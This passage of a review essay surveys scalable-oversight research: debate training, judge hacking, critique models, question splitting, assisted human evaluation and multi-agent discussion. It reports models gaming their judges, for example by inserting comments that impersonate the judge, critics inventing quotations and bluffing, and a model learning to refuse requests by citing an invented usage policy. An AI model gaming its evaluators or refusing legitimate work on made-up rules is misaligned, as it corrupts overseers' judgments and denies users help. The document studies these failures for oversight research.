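Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is 85 percent accurate, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.58. If the generator learns to produce solutions that the judge accepts, and the judge now accepts 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77 percent, but the coefficient falls to 0.24.

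Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The reward kept rising, while the generator's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off without declining. The highest accuracy on problems outside the training set was:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Solution only | 72.63% |
| Critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

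True answers beat the judge alone by 4.67 points, and debate recovered 2.11 of them, or 45 percent. This percentage is fragile because the top figure comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 57 percent if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37 percent if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and estimated a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

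### Why stability matters more than the peak

The researchers could find each peak in accuracy only because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to assess dams would see the reward keep rising, with no sign of when accuracy began to fall. She would probably stop training too late, and without a critic she would lose much more than two points of accuracy by doing so.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Still, accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and held until the end of the run, so any decline would have come later.

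Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did 60 percent of the way through. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate prevented most of this, although the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

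The critic was less impressive. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled over wording, used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving the same way as a critic instructed to attack.

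Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic in principle, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. They worry that judge hacking by the critic may force restrictions that also keep out good criticism.

A separate experiment suggests that part of the difficulty lies with the judge. The researchers trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The first result shows that the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, so an inability to do so was not the main obstacle. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind.

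Training also overrode instructions to give false answers. A generator given these instructions started with much lower accuracy but reached a similar peak, with or without a critic. The researchers rightly call this a mild test, because a model that had learned a hidden goal might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### More turns and more words

Adding a rebuttal to the critique helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were least reliable when it saw only the solution, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable with a critique and rebuttal. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. A generator trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.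 The rebuttal did not help the normal judge, much as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training.

This supports the length condition for judges that can't solve the problem themselves, though the extra turn didn't make the debate more honest. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator answered with capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge focused more on mathematical details than it did without the rebuttal.

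In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long critiques. Accuracy collapsed because a generator that loses whatever it writes has nothing to learn from. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, with similar accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

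In the dam debate, 150 words would be plenty to point out the strength table and the note beneath it, but might not be enough to explain why a calculation method that suits new concrete doesn't suit an old foundation. A word limit therefore works best when a flaw is easy to show, but a supervisor can't know in advance whether it will be.

### Why the two training experiments disagree

In the Qwen experiment, the judge became less reliable as the debaters trained, whereas debate kept the judge reliable in DeepMind's experiment. The word limit probably explains much of the difference. DeepMind's critic also dominated the debate when it had no word limit, and the Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per speech, or several hundred words.

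The choice of problems may also matter. Kenton and colleagues note that Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why the other team restricted the length of the model's reasoning. A critic gains less from honesty when more of the solutions are right. If 90 percent are right, a critic that attacks only wrong ones can win at most one debate in ten, so training rewards bluffing. If 70 percent are right, an honest critic can win up to three in ten.

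The Qwen team's main judge was also much weaker relative to its debaters than DeepMind's was. DeepMind's weakened judge also fell for bluffs, which suggests that this gap matters. Speaking last can't be the main explanation, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment. But that critic had only one speech, so it couldn't first agree and then reverse itself. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

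The findings also conflict on whether the critic needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary critic about as useful as an optimized one, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. One likely reason is that a generator can learn to get past a fixed critic during a long training run, but can't learn from a choice among 20 solutions to one problem.

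DeepMind's experiments with less training data support this. When trained on true answers for a fifth of the problems, a generator did much better on those problems than on new ones. But when trained on a judge's verdicts, it won approval almost as well on new problems as on the ones it had trained on. A generator can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

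### How much a better judge helps

In the October study *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asks whether judge hacking depends on the judge itself or on how far the judge is ahead of the model. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school arithmetic problems, using fixed judges and no critic. The table shows results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) over 150 training steps.

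| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, this model's accuracy stayed roughly level, so the declines came from the judges' verdicts. The errors were ordinary. In one problem, three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the answer.

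If the judge's lead over the model determined how quickly the model learned to fool it, a judge with a larger lead should take at least as long to fool. Wang chose two comparisons in advance that could contradict this, and both did. In one, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, but the 0.5B model fooled its judge after roughly 26 steps, while the 1.5B model took roughly 90.

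Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were less deeply fooled after it, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead over the model. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight is meant for the reverse situation. The judges answered in a single word, without reasoning first.

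A judge that reasons is harder to fool, but it can still be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. After this training, judges with and without reasoning performed fairly similarly on a fixed set of answers, but they differed greatly as sources of reward. Models trained against non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges while their scores from the large judge fell. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from the large judge as well.

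Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled both the large judge and GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark. On creative writing, the model won about 90 percent of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. Liu and colleagues trained it without a critic, which could have pointed out that the policy did not exist.

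### Training under the newer rules

When these experiments included a second player, both sides argued in free form and didn't have to narrow their dispute. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) instead trained models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. Both players learned degenerate strategies, such as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, and the debates didn't become more truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are fundamentally mismatched with what models learn through training, and that lack of scale doesn't fully explain the failure.

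The experiment is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Both players started as Llama 3.2 1B, which before training sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and the prover's weights changed at most 20 times. The theorem behind the protocol assumes an estimator that can play well, which a model this small may be unable to do. We don't yet know whether a capable model would learn the honest strategy under these rules.

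## Experiments on splitting questions, critiques and assisted evaluation

Researchers have tested amplification and recursive reward modeling much less than debate. Most experiments cover a single step, such as splitting one question, writing one critique or giving one person an AI assistant, but both proposals require these steps to work many times in a row.

### People who each see one part

The research nonprofit Ought ran some of the first tests of factored cognition. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims because a step looked implausible, but they disagreed about individual steps so often that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.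 If people independently judge each step correctly 90 percent of the time, they will approve all five steps of a valid argument only 59 percent of the time.

A year later, OpenAI tried splitting on a much larger task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could give feedback on any one step without reading the book. Readers who knew the books gave about 5 percent of the final summaries a 6 out of 7, roughly the average score for summaries written by people.

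Mistakes in the early summaries carried over into later ones, because the model wrote each higher-level summary from its own earlier output. Many of the final summaries also read like lists of events. Whoever summarizes chapter two doesn't know how the book ends, and may leave out the detail that explains the ending. A summary of the dam report could fail in the same way if the model left out the date of the test cylinders, which seems unimportant until someone reads the chapter on aging concrete.

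### When the original question disappears

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The model divided each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered them. It passed the answers it was unsure of to people recruited online, then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows accuracy on questions where the model had little confidence in its own answer.

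| Questions | People alone | Model alone | With splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that take several searches | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard expert questions | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

Splitting helped when the parts were separate facts that someone could look up. On the stories, the model answered almost all the smaller questions itself, and the result was no better than its own direct answer. The drop in science is uncertain because there were only 12 questions and the correct option always came first, which may have inflated the score of people working alone.

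The experiments also included conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving its user. With splitting, every answer about these conversations was wrong. In one, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away. Better answers to these questions would not have helped, because none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Each of the three sets contained at most ten conversations, but the cause of the failure is clear.

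In amplification, a person does the splitting, and she might have kept the original question in mind, but she would still need to know what to look for. If she split the dam question into checks of the arithmetic in each table, she could get a correct answer to every one and never ask whether the strength figure suits an old foundation.

Some of the smaller questions may also be hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, which experts may disagree about. Splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

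### Critics that notice more than they explain

In recursive reward modeling, the assistant's job is often to find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the model criticized a summary for placing a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. People found about 50 percent more flaws when they could read the model's critiques. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them.

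Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticize. This is encouraging for recursive reward modeling.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model can tell whether an answer has a flaw with how well it can say what the flaw is. They found no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models grew. Even a large model may have relevant knowledge that it leaves out of its critique. That is a problem for the supervisor, because she can check a specific criticism but can only trust or distrust a bare verdict that the report is flawed.

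Critics also report flaws that don't exist. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. It also invented bugs, but people working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

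*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls this a mixed result because the team could not outperform the model. The team didn't find more bugs, but the human contributed by removing false alarms. Someone has to check every invented bug, and a supervisor who can't do that reliably needs help judging the critiques.

### Critiques of critiques

Judging a critique could be easier than writing one, just as judging an answer is supposed to be easier than producing it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 college graduates and five sets of 64 exam questions. Some people answered the questions. Others read two of those answers, criticized them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people also read two of these critiques before answering.

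Accuracy rose at each level. In mathematics, it went from 66 percent for the original answers to 83 percent after one round of criticism and 91 percent after two. But people at the higher levels also had more of other people's work to draw on. The researchers therefore compared the second level with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took the same total effort. The advantage shrank to between zero and four percentage points, at most about three questions out of 64. They tried a third level on two sets, where it beat the best equal-effort vote by about three and four points.

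The results were less consistent when people judged the work of AI models that were better than them at the task. The table shows how often the people were right.

| Test and model | No help | Reading AI answers | Adding AI critiques | Adding critiques of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
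| English, Qwen2.5 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from reading the model's answers. In three of the four rows, people did worse with the last level than with the one before it. The drops are too small to show that the extra level does harm, but they don't support the idea that evaluation keeps getting easier. Wen and colleagues describe the results as promising, which fits the first one or two levels better than it fits the recursion.

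Models mostly gained little from criticizing their own work. When both answers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 13.6 percent of the time. When both critiques at the next level were wrong, it recovered 4.8 percent of the time, and when both were wrong one level higher, 2.7 percent. The questions still answered wrongly at higher levels are probably the hardest, which explains part of this decline. Even so, when both inputs share an error, the next review usually fails to correct it.

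### Weak critics for strong models

A critic may not need to judge the final answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could be vague, for example by suggesting that the reasoning had missed a condition.

Accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. On 60 competition mathematics problems it rose from 71.7 to 75 percent, a difference of two problems, although the critic could solve only 40 percent of them itself. But the comparison group never revised its answers, and a strong model might have done as well if simply asked to try again, so these figures don't show how much the critic contributed.

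Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would have after reading a helpful critique. Accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7. On science questions it rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training.

During training, the researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, which they could check because they had the right answers. This matters for oversight because a supervisor without the answers would have to separate the good critiques from the bad ones herself, and misleading critiques made revisions worse in the earlier tests.

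### People who question a chatbot

In the simplest kind of assisted evaluation, a person talks to the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable at a task than ordinary people but less so than experts. People answered multiple-choice exam questions from many fields, and questions about QuALITY stories that they had only five minutes to study.

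On the exam questions, people answered 57.2 percent correctly alone and 75.4 percent with the model's help. The model alone scored 65.6 percent with the best prompting. On the stories, people improved from 48.6 to 76.8 percent with the model, whose own best score was 66.9 percent. Some participants informally cross-examined the model by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between.

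These averages come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task for doing better alone than the model did. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor would never see. Bowman and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, each extra turn was associated with 7 percent lower odds of a right answer (an odds ratio of 0.93). For someone with a 75 percent chance of answering correctly, ten more turns would correspond to a chance of about 59 percent. On the stories, the number of turns was not significantly related to accuracy.

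This doesn't show that talking to the model made people less accurate. People probably ask more about hard questions and still get more of them wrong, so difficulty alone could produce the pattern. Another explanation, from Recchia and colleagues, is that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100. If she guesses among four options on the other 60, she will get about 55 right in total. If she instead accepts the model's answers on those 60, and the model is right on 60 percent of them, she will get 76. Both figures are close to the actual results, and she never has to evaluate anything the model tells her. As models improve, she will know better than they do on fewer questions.

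The gain on the stories is better evidence of oversight, since nobody could know the plots in advance. Participants asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text, so they could use the model to find relevant passages and check those passages themselves.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, from law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right 75 percent of the time. Participants were right 71 percent of the time, less often than if they had accepted every answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, which made them more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

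The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. It had 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions from similar fields:

1. They said how likely they thought each of two answers was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

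Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted its answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Good research should, on average, lower confidence in a wrong answer. Participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so what they read did influence them. But many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

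This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. GPT-4's suggestions did little to counter it. Experts thought only 39 percent of the questions it suggested about its wrong answers would help a nonexpert find the right answer. A supervisor checking the dam report might likewise look up test cylinders, learn that engineers use them everywhere, and become more confident in the wrong figure.

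The participants were laypeople working on specialized topics, and experts might have done better. Recchia and colleagues also say that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can avoid some of this bias by not giving its opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and asked people to check the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers varied how much of the fact-checker's work people could see.

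People were right 69.3 percent of the time working alone and 73.3 percent of the time with only search results and selected quotations. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Showing two complete cases for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate, didn't help either.

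Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7 to 91.3 percent when people with this evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the fact-checker judged the rest. The approach may not work as well on other kinds of questions. When Xu and colleagues divided a much wider range of questions between people and a model by confidence, they gained only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The model was often just as confident on questions where people could have corrected its answer.

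In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at checking facts, and the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Assistance that included reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made them less accurate. Developers who use recursive reward modeling would therefore have to keep testing whether assistance still improves evaluators' accuracy.

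## Longer reasoning and group discussion without a judge

A large body of research leaves out the judge. Several AI agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the final one. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but it doesn't test debate as an oversight method, because the agents aren't assigned sides to defend or rewarded for winning, and they have no weaker supervisor to convince. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, distinguish the two kinds of debate and note that some researchers call the version without a judge "deliberation".

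These experiments are relevant only to the length condition, which is whether accuracy rises when models exchange more messages or when one model reasons for longer. Removing the rebuttals from judged debates often made little difference, but extra rounds without a judge often lower accuracy.

### Voting before talking

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with a simple vote on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Five copies of a model answered independently, then either voted immediately or discussed the question first. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

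| Model | One copy | Immediate vote | Vote after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Discussion helped on some question sets. Qwen's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 83 percent with an immediate vote to 86 percent after two rounds of discussion, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99 percent to 67 percent after three rounds.

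To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model it as a martingale, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. For example, a gambler's money goes up and down over a series of fair bets, but no bet makes her richer on average. In a discussion, the quantity is an agent's belief in the correct answer, meaning the probability that it will give that answer.

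Suppose three agents choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each starts with two points for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so it gives the right answer two times in three. All three state an answer, and each agent then adds one point to an answer for every agent that stated it, including itself.

| Right answers stated | Probability | Each agent's new points | New belief in the right answer |
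| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2 right, 4 wrong | 33.3% |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3 right, 3 wrong | 50.0% |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 66.7% |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5 right, 1 wrong | 83.3% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly two thirds, because the groups that move away from the truth offset those that move toward it.

Voting does help. A vote taken before any discussion is right whenever at least two of the three agents are right, which happens 74.1 percent of the time. If the agents vote after one round of discussion, the figure falls to 72.4 percent, because agents that have heard the same answers are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

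The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, as it does here. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a strong refutation and a guess each add one point. The theorem therefore can't show that good arguments fail to move models toward the truth.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested how seeing others' reasons, and not just their answers, affects a model's answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. About 37 percent of answers changed when the copies reconsidered alone, so a copy that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it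 anyway.

On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2 percent after reconsidering and 45.9 percent after reading the others' reasons. But the majority vote on the full set was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering, reading the reasons changed the group's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

The number of peers giving an answer also strongly influenced the copies. When the researchers controlled what the four peers said, a copy was right 14 percent of the time if one peer had the right answer, 61 percent if two did and 89 percent if three did. Of the copies that changed to a peer's answer only after seeing reasons, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. This is poor evidence for the premise, though five copies of one model may have had little new to offer each other.

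### What a good critique adds

Discussion can beat voting if agents favor correct reasons over incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case, using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for an immediate vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that a weaker signal is enough in theory. If agents report confidence that tracks correctness, and others weight their answers by it, belief in the right answer rises on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes Hu and colleagues' rival theory, which also gives conditions under which discussion beats voting.

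Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the martingale model to calculate how much a good critique is worth. Each agent now also adds points based on its own critique of what it has read. The critique advantage, δ, is the number of extra points this gives the right answer, compared with dividing the same points according to the agent's current belief. The expected rise in belief in one round is

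δ / (points the agent already has + points it adds in the round).

The denominator grows every round, so a constant advantage brings a smaller gain each time. The guaranteed total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

In the three-agent example, suppose each critique is worth one point and δ is 0.1. The first round raises the expected belief by 0.1/7, or 1.4 percentage points. The first ten rounds raise it by 5.4 percentage points in total, the next ten by 1.6, and the twenty after that by 1.7.

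Meanwhile, because the agents read the same messages, their answers become more alike. This makes their vote less reliable, just as shared errors make a panel of judges less reliable. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall, as it did on three of the four sets of math problems that Liu and colleagues used.

They also trained models to benefit more from discussion, by showing a model two of its own solutions and rewarding it for reaching the correct answer. With ordinary training, one round of discussion among five copies of Qwen3 8B changed accuracy from 54.2 to 53.6 percent. With the new training, a round of discussion raised accuracy from 56.7 to 61.6 percent. This is good evidence that models can learn to judge each other's reasoning, but the training relied on known answers.

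### A large gain in one round

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. Two teams of agents, one based on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3, turn a planning problem described in words into equations and code. A program called a solver then computes each team's result. If the results differ, each team reads the other's work and revises its own.

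On a set of complex problems, accuracy rose from 54.1 percent with no discussion to 79.3 percent after one round. On an easier set, it fell from 93.4 percent after two rounds to 92.5 percent after three, a difference too small to mean much by itself.

Discussion probably accounts for little of the first jump. The starting figure is the same as the score of plain GPT-4o, without the library of solved problems that the teams consult. With that library, the GPT-4o team reached 79.3 percent and the DeepSeek team 78.4 percent before any discussion. The full system reached 81.1 percent.

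A harder set of problems gives better evidence. Both teams began with a wrong answer on 34 percent of them, and in about a quarter of those cases discussion led the teams to the right answer, which they could not have reached by choosing between their original answers.

Teams can change positions erratically before they agree. In one problem about buying paint, one team allowed fractions of a can, for a cost of $68.06, and the other required whole cans, for $78.00. After the first round, each team had switched to the other's position. They agreed on whole cans only in the third round. The solver could calculate both costs but could not determine whether a shop sells part of a can.

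### Argumentative drift

As a discussion gets longer, it can move away from the question or from a correct answer. This is called argumentative drift. In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents discussed ten kinds of task for seven turns, although 99 percent of the groups first agreed within two turns. On a difficult exam covering many subjects, the group's answer got worse over the discussion for 8.7 percent of questions and better for 4.0 percent. On three sets of reasoning problems, answers got worse only slightly more often than they got better.

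Translation scores fell in 69.9 percent of cases and rose in 13.2 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the score measures similarity to a reference translation, and agents that keep rewording a good translation can lower its score without making it worse.

Most discussions that drifted did not recover. The group returned to its earlier standard in 9 percent of drifting discussions about translation and 45 percent of those about ethics questions. Eight experts read 170 drifting discussions and most often blamed a lack of progress (35 percent), poor feedback (26 percent) or unclear statements (25 percent). In the main experiments the agents could see only the previous turn and the current solution, which must have made it harder to follow the discussion.

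Agents also give up correct answers to agree with others. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three models on three sets of questions, and two rounds of discussion made the vote less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Every group did worse on common-sense questions, including groups with two strong models and one weak one. On a general-knowledge exam, one group's accuracy fell from 40 to 28 percent, while a group of three different models gained 5.6 points. The instructions may have encouraged agents to give in by describing the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice".

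An agent that gives in to the majority may still retain its original view internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal activity of four models as they complete statements that depend on an unstated fact, such as which country the Sagrada Família is in. In three of the models, agents that adopted the majority's answer still represented the fact behind their original answer. Counting them as persuaded would therefore overstate how much the group agrees. Seeing its own earlier answer can also help an agent resist. One small model gave in 8 percent of the time when it could see that answer and 89 percent of the time when the researchers hid it.

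### One model reasoning for longer

A model can also become less accurate when it reasons alone for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant mathematics. In one, they told the model it had an apple and an orange, added some statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but was right only 85 to 90 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest reasoning to 30 percent for its longest.

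The figures for R1 don't show that length caused the errors. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so the longest may be the ones where the model had already gone wrong. When they used instructions to vary the length, R1's accuracy stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4 got worse with length in both tests, which is stronger evidence that length causes errors, though newer models may handle such distractions better.

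Longer reasoning can also lead a model to replace a good first guess with a worse one. When predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

On questions about future events or contested opinions, more reasoning can entrench an early belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the martingale differently, to measure this entrenchment. A rational person can't predict which way new reasoning will move her belief, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. A martingale is therefore desirable here. Belief in the true answer should still rise on average, but only someone who already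 knew the answer could predict the direction.

He and colleagues estimated a number, *M*, from the equation

change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant.

For a rational reasoner, *M* is zero. If *M* is 0.1, a model that starts 80 percent confident moves 3 percentage points further upward in one step, on average, than a model that starts at 50 percent. *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged about 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions. Forecasts were less accurate where *M* was further from zero.

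Opposition seemed to help on forecasts, where *M* was never significantly different from zero when a model argued with a copy of itself. But *M* was positive in every debate setup about whether a conference should accept a research paper.

### Where longer reasoning pays off

Longer reasoning brings large gains on problems with checkable answers. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that it generally makes models more capable, and that it can help more than making the model larger. Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without R1's training in long reasoning. On the hardest optimization problems, R1 was right 47 percent of the time and V3 26 percent. On one of the easiest sets, R1 was right 90.3 percent of the time and V3 95.2 percent.

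When answers can be checked, developers can reward the reasoning that leads to correct ones, so a model can learn when to continue and when to abandon an approach. Machine-checked proofs can also grow longer without becoming less reliable. The dam's supervisor cannot check the choice of strength figure in this way, and a model that reasons about it for longer may only become more confident in its first answer.

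## Whether persuasion of people favors truth or falsehood

The recognition condition would be easier to meet if people generally found true arguments more convincing than false ones. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this outside oversight research, usually by having an AI system argue with someone and measuring the person's beliefs before and after.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give reasons to expect persuasion to favor truth and reasons to expect it to favor falsehood. People are less gullible than most of us assume, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. Now that AI can produce arguments with almost no effort, the side with the better evidence should win. But an argument may only need statements that look like evidence to persuade people, and someone willing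 to invent them can pick the most convincing ones.

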